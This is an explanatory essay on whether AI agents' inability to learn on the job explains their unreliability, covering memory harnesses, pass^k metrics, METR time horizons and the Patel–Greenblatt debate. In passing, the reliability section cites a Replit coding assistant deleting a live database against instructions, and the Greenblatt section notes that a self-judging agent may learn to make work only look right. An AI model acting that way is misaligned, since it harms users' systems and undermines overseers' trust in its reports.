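# Missing on-the-job learning as a cause of AI agent unreliability

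## What a deployed agent remembers and how its reliability is measured

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as programs that search a mailbox or change a database, and reading the results. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. Most agents have frozen weights, which means that the numbers that determine how the model responds to a given text are set in training and don't change while the model is in use. An agent that makes a mistake on Monday can therefore make the same mistake on Tuesday. A new employee makes mistakes too, but makes fewer after learning the office's customs and being corrected a few times. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that agents' inability to learn on the job is a major obstacle to general-purpose AI. It is also a natural explanation for why agents remain unreliable.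 Whether that explanation is right depends on what kinds of failure agents have and how much remembering a lesson would help prevent each kind.

Developers adjust a model's weights after the first round of training, but they do so in large batches before release. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. Letting every conversation alter the model would be risky, because malicious users could train it to behave badly, and even well-meaning ones might gradually erase what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

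### One task from start to finish

Suppose an agent works in the accounts department of a firm that shares its building with a sister company. The manager asks it to enter the cleaning contractor's invoice in the ledger. Most products then follow much the same steps, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its text, runs its actions and stores anything kept between tasks. It starts a task by assembling a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the manager's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the invoice. The harness opens the file, appends the contents to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which then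 requests the supplier's record, and after that a ledger entry for the full amount. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model has no more tool calls to make and tells the manager that the invoice is in the ledger.

The manager notices that the agent posted the invoice as one entry, when it needs two because the sister company pays 40% of the cleaning bill. She types the correction, the harness adds it to the prompt, and the agent reverses its entry and posts two new ones. If the contractor sent three more invoices that afternoon, the agent would probably split them correctly too, because the correction would still be in the prompt. This is in-context learning, in which a model does better because of the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. OpenAI first demonstrated it in 2020 with GPT-3.

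Even within the session, the model itself retains very little. Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the harness sends the conversation so far with every call. All of that text has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can handle in one call. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls to answer a single user request, so long sessions reach the limit. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the record with a shorter one meant to represent it. A detail like the 40% share could be lost at that point, hours before the session ends.

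Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for developers who build on its agent platform, says that each session starts with a fresh context by default and that any state the agent built up in the last one is gone. The ledger entries survive, and the transcript may too, since Anthropic's platform keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. But a transcript has no effect on the next session unless something puts it back into a prompt. When next month's invoice arrives, the agent starts with the same weights and instructions as before, and it will probably post the whole bill to one company again. It might avoid the error if it looked up last month's entries and copied the split, but nothing in the set-up ensures that it looks them up.

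An agent carries over only what its harness saves and loads again. On Anthropic's platform, a developer can attach a memory store, a directory of text documents that the agent reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. The guide lists prior mistakes among the things worth keeping there. At the start of every session, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, loads instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes from their corrections. Anthropic advises users to add a line to the instruction file when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, which implies that repeated mistakes are expected. The documentation also warns that the agent treats these files as context and that nothing forces it to obey them, so it may not apply a saved lesson.

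### Continual learning and its four routes

Continual learning is improvement over a sequence of tasks while keeping what was learned earlier. A compact way to write it down comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work. Let θ stand for the model's weights and s for the state that the harness stores outside them: memories, notes, reusable procedures. Let e be the experience available for learning, which covers records of what the agent did and any feedback on it. Learning is then an update

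(θ, s) → (θ′, s′)

in which some procedure takes the old weights, the old stored state and the new experience, and returns new values for either or both. For an agent with frozen weights the update shrinks to (θ, s) → (θ, s′). Everything such an agent will ever learn on the job has to pass through s. In the accounts department, where the harness saved nothing, s′ was the same as s and the manager's correction taught the agent nothing that lasted.

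There are four routes by which the correction could have reached next month's session:

- Long context keeps the whole record. The harness saves the session, correction included, and puts it back in front of the model next month. θ stays as it was and s grows by a full transcript.
- Written memory keeps a lesson drawn from the record. θ again stays as it was, and s gains a line such as "the sister company pays 40% of the cleaning bill".
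- A weight update trains the deployed agent on the episode. θ changes, and the lesson no longer takes up room in the prompt.
- Retraining is the work of the developer, who collects episodes from deployment and produces a new version of the model. θ changes for every customer who moves to that version, whenever it comes out.

A transcript contains everything the manager typed, including remarks that turn out to matter later, while a note contains only what its writer thought worth keeping. A weight update may alter the agent's behaviour on tasks unrelated to cleaning bills. A developer who retrains a model for thousands of firms has little reason to include one firm's arrangement with its sister company, but may well teach the model to check how a bill was split last time.

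Most current practice is on the s side of the formula. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of model and harness, all with frozen weights and stored state that carried over from task to task. Each of its 120 tasks is a sequence of five assignments in one professional role. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and an agent must pass each to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even though it received diagnostic feedback after a failed submission and could revise once. These low rates do not directly measure learning, because they do not distinguish between an agent that failed because it kept nothing useful from the previous assignment and one that failed because the assignment was hard. An early failure also prevents an agent from attempting any of the later assignments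 in that task.

### Two agents with the same success rate

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent's failures are the kind that a lesson could fix. Repeating the same task gives some evidence, and *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure based on such repetition. The benchmark has an agent act as a customer service worker for a shop or an airline, while a second language model plays the customer. At the end, it checks whether the agent left the database in the correct state and gave the customer the necessary information. The measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. With k = 1, it is the ordinary success rate.

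Suppose two agents each have 100 different invoices to process. The consistent agent always gets the same 75 right and the other 25 wrong, perhaps because those 25 come from suppliers with local arrangements that aren't in its prompt. The erratic agent has a 75% chance of success on every invoice. Both have a pass^1 of 75%, and a single run through the invoices would give no reason to prefer one agent to the other.

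Each agent now processes every invoice four times, starting fresh each time. The consistent agent succeeds all four times on the 75 invoices it can handle and never on the others, so its pass^4 is still 75%. The erratic agent's chance of succeeding all four times on an invoice is 0.75^4, or about 32%.

| | Consistent agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 (ordinary success rate) | 75% | 75% |
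| pass^4 (all four attempts succeed) | 75% | 32% |
| pass@4 (at least one of four succeeds) | 75% | 99.6% |
| pass^4 divided by pass^1 | 1 | 0.42 |

The third row shows a measure that programmers often use, and it reverses the ranking. The erratic agent is much better for a programmer who can test four candidate programs and keep whichever works, but a customer whose refund goes wrong can't choose among several attempts. The last row follows *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this family of tests to Southeast Asian languages and divides pass^k by the ordinary success rate so that agents of different ability can be compared. An agent that always does the same thing on the same task scores 1.

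Testers don't know an agent's true chance of succeeding at a task, so they estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Yao and colleagues do this by counting combinations. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average.

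The consistent agent has an obvious lesson to learn. It fails on the same invoices every time, so the failures probably have a stable cause, and one correction per supplier might remove them for good. It is much less clear what to tell the erratic agent. It already processes each invoice correctly three times out of four, so it has the information it needs, and a note repeating that information would not help. General advice might help ("check the total before posting"), and the seemingly random failures may have a hidden cause, such as the wording of the request. But nobody could tell from the failure itself what the agent should learn, whereas the manager could with the cleaning bill.

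Real agents are more reliable on some tasks than on others. On the shop tasks in τ-bench, OpenAI's gpt-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, succeeded about 61% of the time, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if the agent had the same 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had always failed the same tasks. The measured value is well away from both, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and unpredictable on many others.

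That model is old now, but newer ones are also inconsistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. They ran each task five times and, where possible, turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's word choice. Agents, including those using the newest models, often solved a task in some runs and failed it in others. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score (which also covers an agent's robustness to rephrased instructions and the accuracy of its stated confidence) improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to do a task. The study used only one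 harness for each benchmark, so the results might differ with another.

An agent may also fail a task consistently because the test itself is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. An agent graded against a wrong answer key fails every time, so its results look the same as those of an agent that still has something to learn.

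### The reliability tail

The failures that remain once an agent succeeds on most attempts form its reliability tail. Many of them occur in rare or local situations, partly because developers see the common cases early and often, and fix them. No developer has seen the case of the firm that splits its cleaning bill with a sister company, for example. But the tail also includes failures like the erratic agent's, on tasks that an agent usually gets right.

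Even a small share of errors can force a firm to check all of an agent's work. If an agent posts 200 invoices a day and gets 95% of them right, ten are wrong, and since nobody knows which ten, someone has to check all 200. At 98%, only four are wrong, but someone still has to check all 200, so the improvement saves some corrections but hardly any checking. The checking stops only when the remaining errors are so rare or so mild that the firm is willing to let them through. Errors compound when tasks depend on one another. A chain of 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, comes out right 36% of the time, and at 99% per step it still fails almost one time in five.

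Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction between agents whose work is reviewed and agents that act on their own. A coding assistant can be useful even if it fails fairly often, because a programmer reviews its output before it takes effect. When the agent's output is the final action, each failure reaches the customer or the ledger. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable without review.

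One possible way around this is for the agent to flag the cases it is unsure of, so that a person checks only those. This works only if the agent states lower confidence on the tasks it gets wrong than on the ones it gets right. Recent models have become better at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest are worse than their predecessors.

The severity of a failure matters as well as its frequency. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1% would still have a high average. One of their examples is a coding assistant from the software company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

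## The argument from human workers, and the replies to it

### Patel's argument

Patel (2025) formed his view by trying to hand office work to language models. In a June 2025 essay, he describes spending over a hundred hours on small tools for his podcast to clean up transcripts, choose clips to post or help him draft essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, the kind that ought to suit a language model best, but he rated the models five out of ten at them and still pays a person to tidy the transcripts. A new human editor might also start at five out of ten, but his editors have become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience likes. A model stays roughly where it started, however much he rewords its instructions.

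He returned to the subject in December 2025 and June 2026. Taken together, the three essays make an argument with four steps:

1. Workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and get a little better as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Most jobs depend on this kind of local knowledge. The tasks differ from firm to firm and from day to day, so a developer can't train a model on all of them in advance.
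3. Agents pick up context within a session but lose nearly all of it when the session ends, and written instructions or summaries are a poor replacement.
4. An agent therefore stays about as good at a particular job as it was on the first day, and remains too unreliable to hold jobs that it otherwise has the ability to do.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recalls a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher to illustrate the need for local knowledge. The biologist's recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because the slides' appearance depends on how one laboratory prepares them, and building a separate training pipeline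 for each of that laboratory's small tasks wouldn't be worthwhile. A human assistant can do such a task after a few corrections.

Patel based his claim that agents lose what they learn on his own sessions with models. When he wrote an essay with a model, its early suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a whole paragraph and told the model what he had done, its next suggestion was good. By the end of the session, that feel for his style was gone. He doubts that notes could preserve it, and compares the situation to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong for the next one, who has never played before. No student learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. He had seen a milder version of this in Claude Code, which would undo an improvement he had worked out with it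 because the session summary left out the reason for the improvement.

Patel's evidence and expectations changed over the year. In June 2025 he saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into existing models. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, and guessed that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. In December he added an argument based on AI companies' spending. They were paying for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that most of this spending would be pointless if the companies expected their models to learn on the job soon, since people don't rehearse every program they might one day need. He accepted that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training, so that every copy of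 a model can use them, but objected that most jobs also require skills specific to one company.

Patel also rejected the idea that firms are simply slow to adopt new technology. Skilled immigrants find work quickly, and an agent that could read a firm's entire message archive in minutes should be easier to take on than a stranger. If firms still hire the stranger, the agent must lack something. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't identify what the agent lacks. Patel expects that by 2030 companies will have made significant progress on continual learning, but that models still won't be able to do all knowledge work because another missing ability will have become apparent.

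By June 2026 Patel was more optimistic about methods. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he takes seriously the view that learning within a session might be enough, for instance if six months of work could fit into the context window. He replies that lessons have to be stored in the model's weights, because a record that grows with every task takes up too much memory and because people learn by compressing experience into a few general insights. He now stresses the obstacle of sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example. A person can learn plenty from a week in one office, but the usual methods of changing a model's weights need far more data. He once saw no obvious way to solve the problem, but now lists several approaches he thinks should work. He also sketches a scenario for the end of 2027 in which an agent works beside someone for a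 week, gets a thumbs up, and the underlying model absorbs what the agent learned. That is much sooner than 2032, though he isn't betting on it.

The essays are mostly about usefulness, so applying their argument to reliability needs care. Learning on the job is only one of many differences between experienced workers and agents, so it may not explain why the workers are more reliable. A fairer comparison is between an agent and a person on the first day of a job, since neither has learned anything there yet. If the newcomer already makes fewer mistakes, something other than learning on the job explains that difference. How much the newcomer later improves also matters, because that is the most an agent could gain by learning as people do.

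### How much workers learn, and where the knowledge ends up

Economists have measured this improvement in a few workplaces. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed records from a large car maker's assembly plant. Defects per car fell by about two-thirds in roughly the first two months of production as the plant gained experience. Much of the knowledge behind this improvement came through the workers, but most of it did not stay with them. When a second shift started some weeks after the first, without that experience, its defect rate was close to the first shift's at that point.

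The plant had systems for measuring faults and correcting their causes. Suppose a worker reports that doors keep coming out slightly crooked, and an engineer adjusts the clamp that holds them. From then on, everyone at that station fits the doors straight, including people who never heard about the problem. In the notation used for agents, the plant kept most of its lessons in s, outside the learner.

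This result supports Patel's argument by confirming that people's experience on the job can remove most of the errors in a process. But it also shows that the individual worker doesn't have to be the one who remembers, which weakens the case that an agent must learn in its weights before it can be reliable. A car plant is an unusually good place to keep such knowledge outside the worker, however, because it repeats the same operations thousands of times and inspects the results. Nobody keeps a comparable record of why one podcast clip amused the audience and another didn't. The workers also still had to notice the crooked door, which an agent might not do.

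Customer support data give a smaller estimate of the value of experience. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 support workers at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant. Without the assistant, new workers resolved about 2 problems an hour, or about 80% of the 2.5 they resolved after eight to ten months. Workers who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 in about two months. The assistant was trained on past support conversations and suggested replies for workers to send, so it probably gave newcomers some of what their more skilled colleagues knew.

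These curves describe speed more than error rates, and they may overstate learning if weaker workers have left by the tenth month. Even so, they suggest that in some jobs people start with most of their competence, which they gained from years of school, earlier work and ordinary life.

In software, insiders can have a far larger advantage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) compared outside contractors with maintainers on a handful of problems from the code of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Differences in skill may explain some of that gap, and a handful of problems can't support a precise figure, but a factor of five is hard to explain without the maintainers' knowledge of the code.

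So Patel's first premise holds much better for some work than for other work, plausibly because some jobs involve more local detail. Inexperience can also make a worker slow without making the work wrong. The contractors could make up for their lack of experience by reading the code, which took time. An agent reads far faster than a person, so it might need only minutes to do the same. But reading helps only if somebody has written the information down. If the manager knows about the 40% share of the cleaning bill but never recorded it, an agent could read every file in the accounts department and still post the invoice wrongly.

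### Greenblatt: agents usually fail for other reasons

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Patel in a comment on the June 2025 essay. He agreed with much of it, including that learning on the job is useful and that large-scale automation of white-collar work was doubtful without further progress. But he thought that on most useful tasks, agents fail for another reason before the lack of such learning matters. In software engineering, agents at that time could not match what a person did in three hours, and he thought this was usually because the models were bad at working as agents or were confused.

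A person who has spent three hours on a problem hasn't had much time to learn the job either. If agents already do worse than people at that point, most of the gap must come from what each could do before starting. Greenblatt allowed that Patel's podcast work might be an exception, where the inability to learn on the job is what limits agents. Even there, he thought fairly simple fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the desired work) would probably solve the problem, but that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product.

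He also reasoned that if learning were the main obstacle, one would expect more companies to try elaborate ways of training agents during deployment. Since they didn't, he guessed that easier improvements were available elsewhere. This is weaker evidence than his point about three-hour tasks. Even if such training had a large benefit, companies might hold back because it is difficult or because users could teach a model bad behaviour.

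Greenblatt disagreed, too, that human learning is different in kind from the way developers already train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. He thinks people do something similar at work. They notice that something went well or badly, either because a colleague tells them or because they look at the result, and they adjust. In his view AI systems are worse at this in two respects:

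- **Checking their own work.** A learner needs to judge its results in a way that stays accurate when it is trying to score well by that judgement. An agent that rewards itself for ledger entries that look right may learn to make entries look right.
- **Sample efficiency.** A person can learn a lot from one correction, partly by working out what caused the mistake. Reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts, which is a serious handicap when feedback is rare.

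Greenblatt considers both to be differences of degree, and thinks that models are improving at both. By June 2026 Patel had moved towards him on the second, since *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* treats sample efficiency and continual learning as closely connected problems. They still disagree about how far developers can get without solving it. Greenblatt expects developers to compensate with a lot of computing power, many practice environments and far more data than any person sees in a lifetime. Because a developer can copy a trained model, a skill that is expensive to train can serve millions of users. This should work well for skills that many users need, such as reconciling a ledger, but it does little for a fact that matters to only one firm.

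Greenblatt's reply is a judgement about why agents fail, and he gave no count of failures to support it. He could also have been right about 2025 and Patel right about a later year. Better memory would hardly help agents that fail at three-hour tasks because they get confused. But as models become less confused, a larger share of the remaining failures could come from not knowing how a particular workplace does things.

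### Kokotajlo, Lambert and Amodei: other routes to the same ability

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, commented on the same essay that he and Patel differ only about timing. He gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He reasoned that AI systems would first become better programmers than people and then speed up AI research, so that ideas one might intuitively expect in 2032 would arrive in the same year as the research breakthrough. Before that, he imagined, developers would make do with a clumsy version, retraining models every week and eventually every day on data that includes more and more real work.

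In December Patel called the idea behind this reply implausible. Researchers have worked on the problem for most of a century, and he didn't see how automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve it. His objection isn't decisive, because engineers build machines with abilities they lack themselves. But a months-long research project involves learning from failed experiments, and an automated researcher would need some way to do that before it could design a better way to learn.

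In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, questions the comparison with people itself. He argues that trying to make language models more human-like holds the technology back. Aircraft designers were inspired by birds, but they did not get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 by copying birds more closely. Lambert expects systems built around language models to learn continually, though not the way people do. He thinks developers will achieve this simply by continuing to scale up their systems, until the result is indistinguishable from human learning.

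He points out that models can already infer a lot from a few hints in their context, and he had found that ChatGPT's memory feature was getting much better. He thought this would begin to seem magical with the more powerful models he expected over the following 18 months (to early 2027). He also asks, as the AI researcher François Chollet had asked Patel, how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly. If there is no difference, a model that adapts well enough to whatever it finds in its prompt is already learning.

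One difference is how long the adaptation lasts, since the agent in the accounts department adapted to the manager's correction only until the session ended. Lambert replies that the system as a whole can save the correction and supply it again. The car plant supports him, because it removed most of its errors without relying on what individual workers remember. The analogy with flight makes it reasonable to judge agents by whether a mistake recurs, wherever they keep the lesson, but it doesn't show that scaling will stop the mistake from recurring. Lambert and Patel ultimately disagree about whether text can adequately convey what an experienced worker knows. One line is enough to record the 40% share, but text of any length may fail to convey an editor's sense of what will interest an audience.

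Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that this problem, like others before it, is "not as difficult as it seems", Transformer reports. The quoted remark doesn't describe the evidence, so outsiders can't assess it. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

Others disagree. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing and take in new information without overwriting the old. Nobody had shown a system that could do this. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning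 on the job*, the products that updated their weights from use by June 2026 were all learning the same thing from millions of users, rather than different things for different users. That falls well short of Douglas's prediction, although its deadline is the end of the year.

Amodei and Greenblatt also address different questions. If continual learning turns out to be easy, Patel was wrong about how long the problem would last, but he could still be right that the lack of it is what makes agents unreliable today. Greenblatt denies this, and what models have achieved without learning on the job is evidence about who is right.

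### What models gained with frozen weights

METR's measurements provide a test. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have AI agents attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It doesn't measure how long the agent works.

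| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction two months later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects the trend. METR gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

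The horizon grew at least sixteenfold in little more than a year, though none of these models' weights changed while they worked. If missing on-the-job learning had been the main reason agents failed at these tasks in early 2025, later models with the same limitation could not have improved so much. The main cause was something else, which developers largely fixed by training better models, so the trend supports Greenblatt on tasks of this kind.

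However, the tasks favour an agent without experience. They are self-contained, so the instructions and files supply what a skilled outsider needs, and nobody has to know how the firm handled a similar case last month. The human times also come mostly from skilled people who were new to the task. If METR's contractors are typical newcomers, a job that takes one of them 16 hours would take an experienced employee one to three hours. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can replace two days of an experienced employee's work.

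Better models might close even that gap without any learning on the job. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, and other recent estimates put the doubling time of METR's horizons at about four months. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about nine months and an eighteenfold increase about seventeen. But an insider's advantage is partly speed and partly unwritten knowledge. A stronger model can make up for the difference in speed, but it still needs someone to tell it what isn't written down and a way to retain it.

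### The shorter horizon for dependable work

A 50% success rate is also far below what most firms would accept from an agent working alone. METR therefore reports an 80% horizon as well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was about 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The gap follows from the shape of the curve. In METR's model, the odds of success on a task of length t are

odds = (h / t)^a

where h is the 50% horizon and a describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached those odds at a quarter of its 50% horizon, so a was about 1. For 99% success the odds must be 99 to 1, and the same curve gives a task length of 60/99 minutes, or about 36 seconds. That last number is an extrapolation, and one wrongly scored task could shift it a lot. It does illustrate how little a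 50% horizon of an hour promises about work that has to be right nearly every time.

The two horizons don't always grow at the same rate. METR's original estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, made with an earlier version of its task set, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. In nine months, the best models' 50% horizon had grown almost fivefold, while their 80% horizon had not quite doubled. But that comparison covers only two models. Using a longer series, the AI Security Institute found that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months, about as fast as recent estimates for the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon stays at a quarter to a tenth of the 50% horizon, agents become able to do a given task 80% of the time about eight to fourteen months after they can first do it half the time.

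According to these figures, agents with frozen weights have become more dependable as well as more capable. This is evidence against the strong claim that agents can't become reliable without continual learning. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that continual learning would remove failures that better models don't. METR's averages can't show whether the weaker claim is true, because they don't distinguish an agent that fails the same tasks every time, as the consistent agent did with its invoices, from one that fails unpredictably, as the erratic agent did.

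### How the computer-use forecast turned out

Patel also made a forecast about agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had told him on his podcast that reliable agents of this kind would exist by the end of 2026. A user could tell such an agent to do their taxes, and it would search emails and orders for receipts, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form.

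Patel bet against this in June 2025, for three reasons. First, an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which makes each training attempt slow and expensive, and processing images adds to the cost. Second, there is no collection of computer-use recordings comparable to the text on the internet. Third, even ideas that look simple in hindsight take a long time to get working. Two years passed between the releases of GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Patel expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but gave even odds that by 2028 an agent could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week.

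A year later, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he wrote that computer use had indeed progressed much more slowly than coding and mathematics. He was assessing his own forecast, and test scores give a more favourable picture of progress. On OSWorld, a benchmark of short tasks in ordinary desktop programs, OpenAI's first computer-use agent scored 38% in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a revised version of the test, roughly what people had scored on the original.

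Both accounts can be true, because a tax return is a long series of such tasks. An agent that succeeds at 73% of short tasks and can't recover from a failure would complete ten in a row about 4% of the time. As of October 2026, the deadline Douglas and Bricken set is still almost three months away, and Patel's own date is later. So far, Patel's doubts about a week-long project look better founded than any general claim that computer use has stalled.

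None of the three reasons Patel gave in 2025 for the slow progress on computer use was that agents forget what they learn on the job. In 2026 he added that developers can't easily let a thousand copies of an agent practise on the same live website, which is again a problem with training before release. His account of why agents are unreliable at computer use is therefore close to Greenblatt's. He connects it to continual learning through sample efficiency, since a model that learned as much from each attempt as a person does would need neither the recordings nor the thousand copies. But in that case the missing ability is fast learning in general, which could help an agent during training even if it never learned anything on the job.

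The tax example contains both kinds of difficulty. An agent that can't navigate a supplier's website needs better training, and the owner's corrections would be a slow way to provide it. But whether a particular dinner counts as a business expense may depend on facts that only the owner knows. Practice on other people's taxes wouldn't supply those facts, and an agent that retained nothing from last year would have to ask for them again.

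## Which failures a lesson could prevent

A lesson is whatever an agent retains from one task to do better on a later one. It can prevent a failure only if the situation comes up again, the agent failed because it lacked something the lesson contains, and the agent is capable of the task once it has the lesson. The owner's ruling on a business dinner is such a lesson if similar dinners happen every year, but many failures don't meet all three conditions.

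### Four kinds of failure

The agent keeps getting the monthly cleaning bill wrong because it lacks local knowledge. If the harness saves the manager's correction and the agent reads it when handling the next bill, the agent won't repeat the mistake.

A random slip, like those of the erratic agent, is a failure on a task that the agent usually does correctly. For example, the agent might enter 1,540 instead of 1,450 for a supplier whose invoices it has handled correctly dozens of times. Checking each entry might catch some slips, but a developer could have told the agent to do that before its first day, and the agent may also slip while checking.

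Other failures happen in situations the agent has never met. For example, a supplier might go bankrupt, and an administrator might write to ask for payment into a different account. If the agent gets this wrong, the lesson may help with the next bankruptcy, but it comes too late for this one. A general habit learned elsewhere, such as phoning a known contact before changing bank details, might have helped.

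Finally, some tasks are beyond the model's ability. The manager asks what the two companies owe each other after three years in which the cost-sharing rules changed twice and some payments covered several bills. The agent loses track even with every rule and record in its prompt, so a lesson that repeats the rules won't help. A worked solution would help if exactly the same job came back.

Ambiguous instructions can make missing knowledge look like a slip. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists ambiguity as one of three reasons why repeated runs of the same task may end differently, along with randomness in the model and its environment and differences in the plan the agent chooses. If the manager asks for "this month's bills", she could mean the bills dated this month or the ones that arrived this month. An agent that guesses will be right in some runs and wrong in others,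 although she could explain which she means in one sentence.

### What repeated attempts reveal

The share of failures that recur on every attempt, like the consistent agent's failures with invoices, varies a lot between benchmarks. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one mid-range model, GLM-5.1, five times on 32 test cases. The overall quality score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of about one point out of 100, but results on individual cases were far less stable. The agent passed the final check in all five runs on 15 cases, failed it in all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. The developers picked this model because they expected it to be unreliable, so other models may show less variation.

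*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, found the opposite pattern on one group of tasks. Of 13 agents that attempted each task three times, 11 never got all three attempts right on any task in the group, and the best did so on 11% of them. These failures recurred in every round of attempts, so they weren't slips. Repetition can't show whether the agents lacked a rule that someone could have told them or the tasks were too hard.

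Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of stability with a score called outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its score on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04.

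Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.795, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.829. By the formula, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on about six to eight of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on about five to seven. Accuracy rose by 19 points, but the number of tasks with mixed results hardly changed. GPT-5.5 probably gained mostly on tasks that GPT-5.2 had failed every time, and it did so without learning anything on the job.

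Turning off the deliberate randomness in a model's word choice doesn't eliminate these differences. Rabanser and colleagues point to rounding differences in parallel computation, which can vary with the load on a server. They also found that agents tend to choose the same types of action in each run but take them in a different order. Most models coped well with tool errors and timeouts, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. A note about one customer's wording wouldn't fix this general sensitivity to phrasing.

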